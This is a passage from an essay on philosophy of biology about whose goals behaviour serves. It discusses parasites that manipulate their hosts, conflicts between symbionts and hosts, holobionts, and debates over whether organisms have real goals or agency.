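An experiment could test whether workers respond to a nearer result, such as what happens to honey after they store it. The experimenter could give a hive two boxes of comb that were equally empty and smelled the same, and regularly remove honey from only one. If workers that had experienced the removals began to store less in that box, they would be using information about the result of storing. Bees already refill the boxes that beekeepers empty every year, but this doesn't settle the question because most of those bees were not alive when the last honey was taken.

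## Parasites and symbionts: whose goal the behaviour serves

We can say that a worker bee behaves as if she wanted her colony to survive the winter only if we assume that her traits serve one overall goal. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. An organism meets it if its traits evolved because they all contribute to its fitness, or its inclusive fitness. Biologists can give each trait a function without this assumption. But a goal belongs to the whole organism, so if some traits work against the others, there may be no good answer to what the organism is trying to do.

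Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* fail this condition. They carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so that no sperm with a Y chromosome survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a normal male fathers 100 offspring, of which 50 are daughters that inherit his X. A male with the sperm-killing X has far fewer sperm and fathers only 70 offspring, but all of them are daughters, so his X reaches 70 offspring instead of 50. A gene on one of his non-sex chromosomes reaches half his offspring either way, so it reaches 35 instead of 50. Selection on the X therefore favours killing the sperm even though this reduces the fly's reproduction, while selection on the rest of the genome favours stopping it.

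Okasha's other real example is an ant infected with the lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. In the evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws on the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the fluke, which can only mature inside a grazing mammal. Most of the ant's other behaviour still helps the ant or its colony.

An organism can also lack unity because one of its actions defeats the organism's own goal. Okasha imagines a gene that makes a mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread even though the mouse would end up with fewer young. In 1992 Richard Beeman and colleagues described similar genes in flour beetles, which they named *Medea*. When a mother carries one of these genes, it kills any of her offspring that don't inherit a copy.

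Organisms have ways of suppressing such conflicts. Meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, normally gives both versions of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, from only one parent. Okasha argues that these mechanisms usually work so well that treating organisms as agents captures a real pattern that a list of functions would miss.

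### Effects outside the body

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body of the organism that carries it. Genes that affect how beavers build also affect the size of their dams, so selection can act on dams just as it acts on teeth. He applied the same argument to other organisms' bodies. If a genetic difference between two flukes leads to a difference in how the ants they infect behave, the ants' behaviour is part of the flukes' phenotype. Dawkins proposed that behaviour in general tends to promote the survival of the genes responsible for it, whichever body they are in.

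This claim is about differences between genes, so researchers can test it. Caterpillars of the spongy moth usually hide low on a tree by day, but those infected with a certain virus climb and die high up, and virus from their remains falls onto the leaves below. In 2011 Kelli Hoover and colleagues deleted a viral gene called *egt*, which makes an enzyme that inactivates a moulting hormone. Caterpillars infected with the altered virus died lower down, and restoring the gene restored the climbing. The experiment showed that a gene in one organism can change the behaviour of another. For most parasites, including the fluke, nobody has identified such a gene.

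An effect on a host is not necessarily an adaptation of the parasite. For example, a person with a fever stays in bed, which doesn't benefit many of the germs that cause fevers.

### Three models of an infected host

A model of behaviour can include a parasite as a disturbance, a second as-if agent or part of a larger unit, and these choices lead to different predictions.

| Model | Why the host's behaviour changes | Expected timing | Expected response of host evolution |
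|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Damage, or the host's own response to it | Follows the damage | Less damage, or better compensation |
| Second agent | It helps the parasite's genes to spread | Follows the parasite's needs | Resistance to the change |
| Larger unit | It helps host and parasite reproduce together | Follows their shared needs | Support for the change |

On the disturbance model, the host still has its own goal and the parasite has pushed it off course, as wind pushes a bird. Any other cause of the same damage should have the same effect. On the second-agent model, the parasite uses the host's body as a means to its own goal. The behaviour should then appear when it helps the parasite and stop when it doesn't, and parasites with opposed needs should interfere with each other. The larger-unit model attributes one goal to the pair, which is reasonable only if they succeed or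 fail together. It clearly doesn't fit the fluke and the ant, because the fluke reaches a sheep only when the ant dies.

### Ants that bite when it is cool

An ant picks up flukes by eating slime balls from an infected snail. Most of the flukes settle in the ant's abdomen, but one or a few move to a nerve centre in its head that controls the jaws. A fluke that moves to the head seems to give up its own chance of maturing, while those in the abdomen can infect whatever eats the ant. Inclusive fitness may explain this, since flukes multiply asexually in the snail and many of those in one ant can be clones of one another.

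An ill ant might also behave strangely, so the details of the behaviour matter. For *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, Gasque and Fredensborg (2023) watched four anthills in a Danish forest on 13 days over a year. They recorded 1,264 ants biting plants and glued numbered tags to 172 of them. They found flukes in 97 per cent of the 174 biting ants they dissected, and in none of 80 ants taken at random from the nests.

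Biting was most common early and late in the day, but temperature explained this better than time of day. In the statistical model, each extra degree lowered the odds that an ant was biting by about 10 per cent, and time of day had no significant effect once the model allowed for temperature. Of 30 tagged ants that were biting one evening, 29 were in the same place the next morning. On warm days ants let go and later bit again, sometimes repeatedly. In October, when the temperature peaked at 11.5 degrees, many held on all day.

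This pattern would benefit the fluke. Deer and other grazers often feed around dawn and dusk, when it is cool, and an ant that clung to the grass in hot sun might die, along with its flukes. An ant that returns to its nest can climb again the next day. Gasque and Fredensborg propose that the sensitivity to temperature is an adaptation that both exposes the ant to grazers and protects it from heat.

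The proposal is plausible, but the field data do not establish it. Nobody counted how many ants the deer ate at different temperatures. Temperature also affects most of an insect's chemistry, so an accidental effect of the fluke on the jaw nerves could also vary with temperature. Some ants bite onto plants when they sleep, and the fluke may trigger this existing behaviour. *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, which describes images of the fluke inside the ant's brain, cites reviews that treat ignorance of mechanisms as the main obstacle to telling manipulation from mere sickness. A useful test would be to infect the same kind of ant with flukes from places where grazers feed at different temperatures. If the flukes are adapted to their grazers, the ants should let go at correspondingly different temperatures.

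### Two parasites with opposed interests

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* is a better test because its needs change. It lives first in a copepod, a crustacean about a millimetre long, then in a stickleback that eats the copepod, and finally in a bird that eats the fish. For roughly its first 11 days in the copepod, the tapeworm can't infect a fish and dies if one eats its host. After that, it needs a fish to eat the copepod.

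Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, infected laboratory-bred copepods with tapeworms. Some copepods received one tapeworm at the start, some received one a week later, and some received both. To imitate a failed attack by a fish, they dropped the copepods' containers by 3 millimetres, then recorded how often the animals moved. Copepods with a young tapeworm became less active, which makes a fish less likely to catch them. Their activity rose again when the tapeworm was old enough to infect a fish. Uninfected copepods showed no such change.

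For several days, the two tapeworms in a doubly infected copepod had opposed interests. The copepod's activity was indistinguishable from that of copepods with only the older tapeworm. If the two tapeworms' effects had simply added together, it should have been between that level and the level in copepods with only the younger one. Only 18 copepods in this experiment carried both, so a small effect of the younger tapeworm could have gone unnoticed. But a second experiment gave the same result, even when the older tapeworm shared its host with two younger ones that together were about as large as it was.

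This is hard to explain as a general stress response. Two young tapeworms should have caused more stress than one, but they did not reduce activity further. The stress would also have had to disappear just as the tapeworm became infective. Two infective tapeworms did raise activity more than one, as the second-agent model would predict for parasites that both need a fish to eat their host.

On its own, an infective tapeworm did not make copepods significantly more active than uninfected ones. The older tapeworm might therefore only have been switching off its own earlier effect, so the result does not show that it evolved a way to counteract younger ones. Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, repeated the test with a nematode worm, *Camallanus lacustris*, that also passes from copepods to fish. An infective nematode completely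 cancelled a young tapeworm's effect, but an infective tapeworm only partly cancelled a young nematode's. Hafer and Milinski suggest that each parasite has a mechanism for ending its own suppression of the host's activity, and that this mechanism happens to work on other parasites.

A parasite can also change its host's behaviour by taking its food, because hungry animals accept more danger in order to eat. In Hafer and Milinski's (2015) *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, hunger was enough to explain how the same tapeworm changes the behaviour of sticklebacks, and a comparison of hungry and well-fed fish supported this explanation. The tapeworm may therefore suppress its first host's activity by some specific means and affect its second host, the stickleback, just by taking its food. The fish's hunger could still be an extended phenotype if selection had favoured tapeworms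 that cause more of it, but the tapeworm would have to take food anyway, and that alone would produce some of the effect.

Because manipulation harms the host, hosts should evolve resistance to it. Hafer-Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, bred copepods for resistance or susceptibility to the tapeworm's effect. The two groups came to differ, but at least partly because selection had changed how active the copepods were to begin with. So copepods may be slow to evolve resistance to the manipulation itself.

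### Parasites in the honey store

The honey in a bee colony can serve parasites as well as the bees that gathered it, and some of these parasites are other honeybees. Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, from the far south of South Africa, can have daughters without mating. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* explains that two nuclei in the unfertilised egg fuse, giving it the double set of chromosomes that a female needs. This happens in more than 99 per cent of eggs from reproducing Cape workers, but in fewer than 1 per cent of unfertilised eggs in other honeybees.

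A queen bee's pheromones, chemical signals that affect other bees, normally keep workers from reproducing. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* describes Cape honey bee workers as the extreme case of escaping this control. When they enter a colony of the neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, their ovaries develop and they produce a scent like a queen's. The colony loses its queen, raises more and more of the invaders' daughters, and eventually dies. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, this has destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. All the parasitic workers in the host's range descend from a single Cape worker.

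The host's workers can serve the invader without a new goal or even a new response. They feed larvae and attend a bee that smells like a queen, as they would in a healthy colony. Those responses evolved because the bees that benefited were relatives, but they now turn the colony's honey into copies of the invader's genes. To say whose goal the behaviour serves, we therefore have to know who benefits, and we may learn nothing about that from the mechanism inside the worker.

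Killing the colony also destroys the parasite's food supply, so the Cape lineage can last only by reaching new colonies. Beekeepers helped it by moving Cape bees north and keeping many hives close together. Host colonies have some resistance, and the same study's title reports a stronger response to sequential infections.

The mite *Varroa destructor* fits the disturbance model better. A female mite enters a cell shortly before workers seal it, feeds on the developing bee and lays a son and several daughters. The daughters have to mature before the bee emerges. *Geographical Distribution and Selection of European Honey Bees Resistant to Varroa destructor* reports that Cape workers spend nearly a day less in the sealed cell than European workers, which is enough to stop the second daughter from maturing. A parasitic Cape bee that grows up in the smaller cell of an *A. m. scutellata* colony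 may also stop the mites from reproducing, simply by filling the cell so completely that the male can't reach the place where they feed and mate.

The mites spread when bees rob infested colonies. In 2019 David Peck and Thomas Seeley reported that when heavily infested colonies collapsed, bees from other colonies stole their honey and carried mites home, and the number of mites in the robbers' colonies rose sharply. Bees rob any weakly defended store, whether or not it has mites, so there is no need to suppose that the mites cause the robbing they benefit from.

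### A plant that forages on plants

Dodder, a parasitic plant of the genus *Cuscuta*, has almost no chlorophyll and lives by winding round other plants and drawing their sap. *Cuscuta species* notes that its seeds are about a millimetre across and can support a seedling for about a week, so the seedling must find a host quickly. *Phytochrome-mediated light perception in dodders drives haustorium development through epigenetic mechanisms* (2026) describes how seedlings grow towards light rich in far-red, a sign of nearby leaves. Some dodder also grows towards chemicals in the air around tomato plants, although *The plant vampire diaries* says researchers have shown this in only one species.

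Kelly (1990), in *Plant Foraging*, measured how much stem a dodder coils round different hosts and compared the results with a model based on the marginal value theorem, the rule for when a forager should leave a patch. The dodder's investment is the length of its coil, and its reward is the growth it gains for each unit of length. Average coiling on a host species was proportional to this reward, as the model predicted. The stem coils before it takes up any food, so the reward can't have caused the difference. Preliminary evidence suggested that chemicals in the host's bark trigger the coiling.

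In *Resource choice in Cuscuta europaea* (Kelly, 1992), dodder stems transplanted onto well-nourished hawthorns were more likely to coil, while those on poorly nourished hawthorns tended to grow away. The stems had not yet fed, so their response to the host can be distinguished from the faster growth that good food would cause.

Koch, Binder and Sanders (2004), in *Does the generalist parasitic plant Cuscuta campestris selectively forage*, questioned the 1990 result. In that study, dodder had coiled round all six host species but had grown on only three in the first 30 days. Including plants on which it could not grow might have produced the apparent match between coiling and reward. In their own experiment, they put 15 hosts in each of 45 boxes, with one, two or three species to a box, and recorded the order in which the dodder attached itself. The dodder attached soonest to the most rewarding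 species and then invested most in it.

A host counted as parasitised only after three attachments, to exclude chance contacts. The result could therefore have a simpler explanation, because a dodder that has begun to feed on a good host may be able to make its next attachments sooner. This objection applies less to the hawthorn experiment, and the two together are reasonable evidence that dodder responds to the quality of its hosts.

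The cues can still fail completely. *Parasitic plants of the genus Cuscuta* reports that dodder also winds round sticks of wood, metal or plastic and tries to penetrate them. Dodder is easy to treat as a second as-if agent, since its growth fits a foraging model. It can benefit from the host's foraging without changing it, because the host's roots keep taking up water and nutrients, and part of what they collect ends up in the dodder.

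### How transmission affects a symbiont's interests

A symbiont lives in close association with another organism, its host, and may help or harm it. Whether the symbiont's interests match the host's depends largely on how it reaches new hosts. A symbiont that can pass only to its host's offspring does best when the host has many of them. One that can also spread to unrelated hosts may gain by using the host's resources to do so.

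In a simple invented model, the symbiont diverts a share x of the host's resources to spreading to other hosts. Its fitness is:

v × (1 − x) + (1 − v) × √x

The weight v, between 0 and 1, is the importance of transmission through the host's offspring. The host's reproduction is proportional to 1 − x. Spreading to other hosts rises with √x, so each further bit of diverted resources helps less than the one before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

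x = ((1 − v) / 2v)²

| Weight of transmission through offspring, v | Best share to divert, x | Host reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.046 | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |

When v is 1, anything that harms the host's reproduction harms the symbiont equally, so modelling the pair as one agent works well. At 0.9 they still have hardly any conflict. At 0.5 the symbiont does best by taking a quarter of the host's resources, so that model would be misleading.

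The exact shares depend on the square root. If spreading rose in direct proportion to x, the best share would jump from nothing to everything as v fell below one half. With the square root, the symbiont still takes everything once v is a third or less, which is unrealistic because a dead host usually can't spread anything for long. The model also leaves out competition between strains in one host, which can favour a strain that takes more before the others do.

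An experiment that Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox reported in 2006 supports the general prediction. They studied algae that live in a jellyfish and supply it with sugars. In some groups they let the algae pass only from parent jellyfish to offspring, and in others they made them move between unrelated hosts. The algae that moved between unrelated hosts evolved to multiply and leave the host faster, and their jellyfish grew and reproduced less.

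### Mitochondria and males

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. They pass only to the host's offspring, so the model sets v at 1 and predicts no conflict. But the model does not distinguish sons from daughters. In most animals and plants, mitochondria pass through eggs and not through sperm or pollen, so males do not pass them on.

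Many plants make both seeds and pollen, and some carry mitochondrial genes that prevent them from making pollen. Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and fathers another 100 on its neighbours. A male-sterile plant fathers none but uses the resources it saves to produce 110 seeds. Its mitochondria are in 110 offspring instead of 100, so the mitochondrial gene spreads. A gene in the nucleus has an even chance of reaching each seed, whether the plant is the seed's mother or father. It therefore reaches 55 offspring instead of 100, and selection favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

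Such restorer genes exist in many species. Wild thyme populations often include both female plants and plants with working pollen. Crop breeders use male sterility to ensure that one variety pollinates another. Inheriting mitochondria from a single parent creates the conflict over pollen, but Okasha counts it among the ways organisms suppress conflict, because it stops two parents' mitochondria from competing in the same cell.

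Some bacteria that live in insects depend almost entirely on their hosts' reproduction to spread, but only daughters pass them on. Some of these bacteria kill sons, which can leave more food for infected daughters. In 2007 Sylvain Charlat and colleagues described a Samoan population of the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* in which such a bacterium had left about 100 females for every male. A gene that blocks the killing then spread, and the sexes were equally common again in fewer than ten generations.

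### Legumes and their bacteria

Beans, peas and other legumes get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia, which live in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar. Each new plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil, so the transmission model predicts that the bacteria will take the sugar and put as little energy as possible into converting nitrogen. One plant also houses many strains, so a strain that saves its energy can still benefit from the plant growth that the others support.

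In 2003 Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested whether soybeans prevent this. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that even capable bacteria could not fix nitrogen. They tried this on whole root systems, half of a plant's roots and single nodules. In each case, the rhizobia prevented from fixing nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others. The plant seemed to reduce the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules, which would slow the bacteria inside.

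A plant can change which bacteria do best by halving the reproduction of those that don't fix nitrogen. Suppose a strain that fixes nitrogen would leave 80 descendants, and one that saves the energy would leave 100. If the plant halves the second strain's reproduction, that strain leaves only 50.

Kiers and colleagues called the plant's response a sanction. The strain was the same with and without nitrogen, so the plant can't have identified a cheating strain by its surface chemistry. It need only respond to how much nitrogen each nodule supplies, much as roots grow in the patches of soil that supply most. Glen Weyl and colleagues argued in 2010 that "sanction" is misleading for this reason. In their view, plants already stopped supplying parts that returned little, and did not need to evolve a punishment that reduced their own fitness. On either account, the response favours rhizobia that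 fix nitrogen. It works less well when a nodule contains two strains, because the plant can't easily cut off one without the other.

### Trade between plants and fungi

Most land plants trade carbon, in the form of sugars and fats, for phosphorus and other nutrients from mycorrhizal fungi, whose threads grow through both root and soil. One fungus can connect to several plants and one plant to several fungi, so either side might favour partners that provide more. In 2011 Kiers and colleagues reported that *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of clover, sent more carbon to fungi that supplied more phosphorus. The fungi in turn supplied more phosphorus to roots that gave them more carbon.

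In 2019, Matthew Whiteside and colleagues tracked phosphorus through a fungal network by attaching fluorescent particles to it. The fungus moved some of the phosphorus from parts of the network where it was plentiful to parts where it was scarce and the root's demand was higher. This resembles a trader taking goods to where they fetch a better price, but local differences in concentration and flow could produce the same movement.

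In 2025 Loreto Oyarte Gálvez and colleagues used a robot to photograph growing fungal networks and tracked more than 500,000 points in them. The fungus spread as a wave of growing tips, followed by threads that absorb nutrients. Threads fused where they met, which limited the network's density. This growth pattern let the fungus explore new soil using relatively little carbon while keeping efficient routes back to the root. Tip growth and fusion between threads, both local processes, seem able to optimise the whole network.

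Exchange between partners is not always fair. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues connected flax and sorghum plants through a shared fungus. The flax provided little of the carbon but received up to 94 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the fungus delivered. The sorghum provided much more carbon for little return, but its growth hardly suffered, perhaps because it had carbon to spare. A market model therefore needs to include what each partner loses by giving, as well as how much it gives.

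### Whether host and microbes form one unit

Some biologists treat a host and all its microbes as a single unit, a holobiont. In 2008 Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg proposed that selection acts on holobionts and on their combined genes, the hologenome. A host's microbes can affect its digestion, its defences and how many offspring it has, so it is often the combination that succeeds or fails. Supporters add that a host's microbes can change faster than its genes, which might help it adapt.

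Nancy Moran and Daniel Sloan objected in 2015 that selection among holobionts can build adaptations only if offspring resemble their parents in their microbes as well as their genes, even when host and microbes depend closely on each other. Many hosts collect most of their microbes from their surroundings. Angela Douglas and John Werren argued the next year that the hologenome view assumes too much cooperation between partners whose interests range from shared to sharply opposed.

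The Price equation makes the point about inheritance precise. Suppose half the hosts in a population carry a helpful microbe and leave 1.2 offspring each, while the others leave 1. If offspring always inherit their parent's microbe, the share of hosts that carry the helpful one rises from 50 per cent to 54.5 per cent in one generation. If offspring instead collect microbes at random from soil where half are helpful, the share stays at 50 per cent, even though the helpful microbe increases reproduction by the same amount. If one in five offspring inherits its microbe and the rest collect theirs from the soil, the share rises to 50.9 per cent.

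Defenders of the holobiont reply that a unit of selection can interact with its environment as a whole even if it does not reproduce as a whole. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd distinguishes these two roles, which removes part of the disagreement. A cow and its gut microbes, for example, can digest grass as a unit without passing on the combination intact. But partners that act together share a purpose only if their traits evolved to serve one goal. That is likely only if they reproduce together or something else aligns their interests, such as a legume's treatment of its nodules.

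Aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera* come close to meeting this requirement. Aphid mothers have passed *Buchnera* to their offspring for more than 100 million years. The bacteria make nutrients that sap lacks, and have lost so many genes that they can't live elsewhere. Honeybees are an intermediate case. A young worker starts with few gut bacteria and acquires most of hers from nestmates. When a colony swarms, the departing bees take their bacteria with them, so daughter colonies can inherit microbes even though workers don't inherit them through the egg. Bees that enter the wrong hive or rob another colony can also spread bacteria between colonies. How far a colony and its gut bacteria share a goal therefore depends on how common this spread is compared with inheritance through swarms.

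## Whether goals without minds are real, and what they show about minds

We can ask how far a colony and its gut bacteria share a goal only if there is some fact about what their goals are. A realist about goals holds that there is such a fact, whether or not it is useful to anyone. An instrumentalist holds that goals are a tool for predicting what organisms do, and that it makes no further difference whether an organism really has one. This disagreement matters outside philosophy because people who accept that plants and bees have goals sometimes go on to credit them with minds, or with interests that we should respect.

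### Real patterns

Many readers took Dennett for an instrumentalist, because he justified the intentional stance by its usefulness. But he went further in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, arguing that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even if nobody ever finds that description. On this view, a goal attribution is true if it captures such a pattern.

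Suppose someone records whether a planktonic animal is in the upper or lower half of a lake at 1,000 known times. A complete list takes 1,000 bits. If the animal is low by day and high by night on all but 20 occasions, the observer can instead state that rule briefly and identify the exceptions in about 138 bits. The saving would exist even if nobody had noticed the rule, so the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion.

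The rule "it sinks in bright light" doesn't mention a goal, though, and it is about as short as "it wants to avoid fish". The second description is better only if it also covers other behaviour, such as going deeper when the water smells of fish, as some plankton do. So a goal is a real pattern to the extent that it replaces many separate rules. This excludes most of the goals that McGregor and colleagues can construct for any deterministic system, because describing the behaviour with those goals is no shorter than listing it.

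Ascribing goals makes a thermostat only slightly easier to predict, because it has few responses, but makes a person far easier to predict. Dennett saw no point between them at which as-if goals become real ones. He also accepted that two observers might use different descriptions, each with its own errors, and that there need be no further fact to decide between them. A realist may object that if a bee's loads fit both a goal of efficiency and a ten-minute limit, at most one of these is the reason she flies home. Dennett could reply that this is a question about her mechanism, which the intentional stance was never meant to answer.

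Okasha's position is compatible with much of this. He doubts that goal-directed processes are a real kind, but he defends treating an organism as an agent if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all serve one end. An organism can have this unity even if its processes have nothing in common with those in another organism.

### Meaning as a cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske required more than a pattern. He held that an organism acts for a reason only if the meaning of an inner state helps to explain why that state causes the movement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he pointed out that a soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words plays no part in shattering it. An inner state could likewise have a meaning and cause a movement without the meaning making any difference.

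Learning can satisfy this condition. Suppose a young forager repeatedly finds nectar in blue flowers, and a brain state that indicates blue comes to make her land. The state came to do this because it indicates blue, so its meaning explains why it makes her land.

Dretske thought that inherited responses fail the condition. His 1999 paper *Machines, Plants and Animals* discusses the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that turns from red to white in midsummer, when the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and hawkmoths take over. Selection explains why there are plants that change colour at that time, but he argued that a particular plant's genes, not selection, explain why that plant does so. By the same reasoning, a worker bee that stores honey because of an inherited response to nectar and empty comb is not acting for a reason.

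Someone who accepts Millikan's account of signs will object that selection sets up a response for the same sort of reason as learning does, only over generations. Dretske's condition also seems too strict, because it implies that a person with an innate fear of snakes isn't acting for a reason when she runs away from one. But it identifies a difference that an experimenter can detect. If blue flowers stop giving nectar, the forager's response changes within her lifetime, whereas a scarlet gilia would keep turning white in a place without hawkmoths.

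### Darwinian paranoia

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2009 that treating evolution as a contest between agents with agendas helps in some contexts but is a trap, because people find it hard to stop. He took the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis, who used it for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

Godfrey-Smith's main example was the selfish gene. Selection needs only parents whose offspring resemble them. But an agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least as copies, so anyone who thinks about evolution in terms of agents will suppose that it needs something long-lasting, such as a gene.

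Dennett replied in 2011 that he had expected the book to give many examples of biologists misled by this way of thinking, but that it gave none. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) tries to provide some. He defines agential thinking as modelling something as if it made a choice to achieve a goal, and argues that because people do this so readily, they shouldn't trust their sense that it explains anything. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, for example, people who watched two triangles and a circle move around a screen described them as having intentions.

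Veit's main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Its cells normally float separately in a beaker of broth. Mutants that produce a glue stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Further mutations produce cells that make no glue but still benefit from the mat, and these multiply until the mat collapses. Biologists called them "cheats" and treated them as a problem for the group. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the mat might reproduce through cheats, which can leave it. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups with a life cycle that included cheats achieved higher fitness than groups from which cheats were removed.

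Veit leaves open whether the mistake was to think in terms of agents at all or only to call these cells cheats. The word "cheats" seems more likely to be the mistake, because someone who treated the whole mat as an agent that "wants" to reproduce might well have compared the loose cells to seeds. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends the neutral terms "producers" and "non-producers", which would avoid the misleading word without ruling out goals.

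Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, add an example from honeybees and their relatives. Biologists once believed that a worker's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, so they overlooked the ways workers collectively control her. Agential thinking clearly misled them here, but it also helped correct the error, because biologists found the workers' control partly by asking what would increase the workers' own inclusive fitness.

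### Agency and function

Desmond makes a different criticism in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. He accepts that organisms can be agents, in the sense that they cause their own behaviour, but denies that goal-directedness is what makes them so. Suppose an organism's behaviour, B, depends on everything it senses, Γ:

B = f(Γ)

Desmond argues that if natural selection designed f, the organism is performing a function and no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. An account of agency based on goals therefore can't distinguish an agent from a well-designed machine.

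Desmond proposes that agency is deliberation, which he finds even in bacteria. In his example, a grazing gazelle sees a lion approach. Selection has given her the goals of eating and of avoiding predators, but when the lion is at a certain distance, the two goals balance and neither determines what she should do. When she runs or goes on eating, she settles the matter herself. Desmond compares this to iron cooling without a magnetic field around it, when its atoms line up in one direction although nothing outside the iron favoured that direction.

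But selection can also shape how an animal makes trade-offs between goals. In 1986 Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill proposed that an animal should flee when the risk of staying outweighs what the animal would lose by leaving. A hungrier gazelle should then let the lion come closer before fleeing. If gazelles follow such a rule, selection had already fixed the trade-off that looked like the gazelle's own decision.

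Desmond also cites a proof that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve all of them. He concludes that no set of commands could fully determine what an organism does in such conditions. This doesn't follow, because the proof concerns finding the best behaviour. If an animal instead uses a simple rule that is usually good enough, its behaviour can be entirely computable.

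Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, defend a notion of goal-directedness that isn't used to pick out agents and doesn't even require a goal-directed system to have a goal. They focus on whether an action can go right or wrong. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, can't detect an injury. They respond to a cue, a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, which is a protein they reliably meet when a blood vessel breaks. A clot that blocks an artery is a mistake, and we can say so without attributing beliefs or desires to platelets.

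This answers Desmond by giving up the link he attacks, since it counts clotting as goal-directed even though clotting is plainly a function. It still needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Hill and colleagues focus on survival but admit that some goal-directed behaviour, such as self-sacrifice, does not extend the organism's life. A bee that dies after stinging a bear has not made a mistake if the sting protects her colony. Judging the sting by inclusive fitness gets this case right, which suggests that the standard comes from selection.

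### A concept without a research programme

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reach the same conclusion about selection and use it to argue against the idea that agency is a distinct property of all living things. They reject the claim that organisms direct themselves towards goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that biological goals are adaptations, which selection explains, and that the only other goals are those that some animals with complex nervous systems represent, so yeast, ferns and mammals do not share a third kind.

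They also reject plasticity and persistence as signs of a goal. Animals and plants end up dead from almost any starting point and despite most disturbances, but nobody thinks death is their goal. They also argue that the concept of agency doesn't lead to experiments. Saying that the body has the goal of healing a wound doesn't predict when healing will fail, and no one can remove the body's agency to see what changes. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco describes agency as a psychological concept and warns that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

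Rosslenbroich and colleagues (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, take the opposite view. Drawing on a history by Jessica Riskin, they describe how some thinkers assigned the agency of organisms to a divine engineer, as Aquinas did with his archer, while others reduced it to the mechanics of the parts. Both groups treated the organism as passive. This history may explain why biologists came to distrust the concept of agency, but it is not evidence that they need it.

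The science writer Philip Ball replies more directly in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, arguing that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake agency, which is a phenomenon, for a rival explanation. Ice melts because heat breaks the bonds between water molecules, yet melting is still real and worth studying. Agency could likewise arise from mechanisms that selection produced and still be real. He adds that we can predict from selection that foxes will chase hares, but not when a particular fox will give up, which depends on its hunger, its experience and whether it has young to look after.

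Ball is right that selection alone can't explain a fox's chase. But DiFrisco and Gawne also allow explanations by mechanism, and the fox's hunger and memory are among the mechanisms behind the chase. To show that "agency" adds something, Ball needs findings about how one organism balances its goals that help explain how very different organisms balance theirs. He describes this as the task for a future theory.

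In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that a scientific account of agency must locate it among the causes of behaviour and show that some explanations need it. Ball can meet the first requirement because he says that ordinary mechanisms produce agency. But the more completely those mechanisms explain behaviour, the harder it is to show that any explanation needs agency as well.

Bourrat and Barron require less for goal-directedness. They accept it in a weak sense, in which physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything the organism does, and reject a strong sense, in which only goals could explain it. Their test is to imagine moving something to a random place within its normal surroundings. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. A heart fails because someone would have to reconnect it. A honeybee colony passes; beekeepers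 routinely move hives. An ordinary worker does badly because she rarely reproduces and soon dies if separated from other bees, so the colony is a better candidate.

The test depends on what one counts as normal surroundings, and passing it doesn't show that something has a goal. For Bourrat and Barron, talk of goals is also useful for things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" neatly summarises what would otherwise fill a book. On this view, DiFrisco and Gawne are right that agency is not an extra cause, but biologists may still use goals to find hypotheses, as long as they then look for the mechanism.

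### The dispute over plant cognition

Some plant scientists and philosophers attribute cognition as well as goals to plants. Lee reviews their evidence in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, follow the sun by day and turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they continue to do so for several days without a sun to follow. *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when someone drops it 15 centimetres, but stops folding them after several harmless drops. A Venus flytrap closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, and it registers the first touch as a stored electrical charge.

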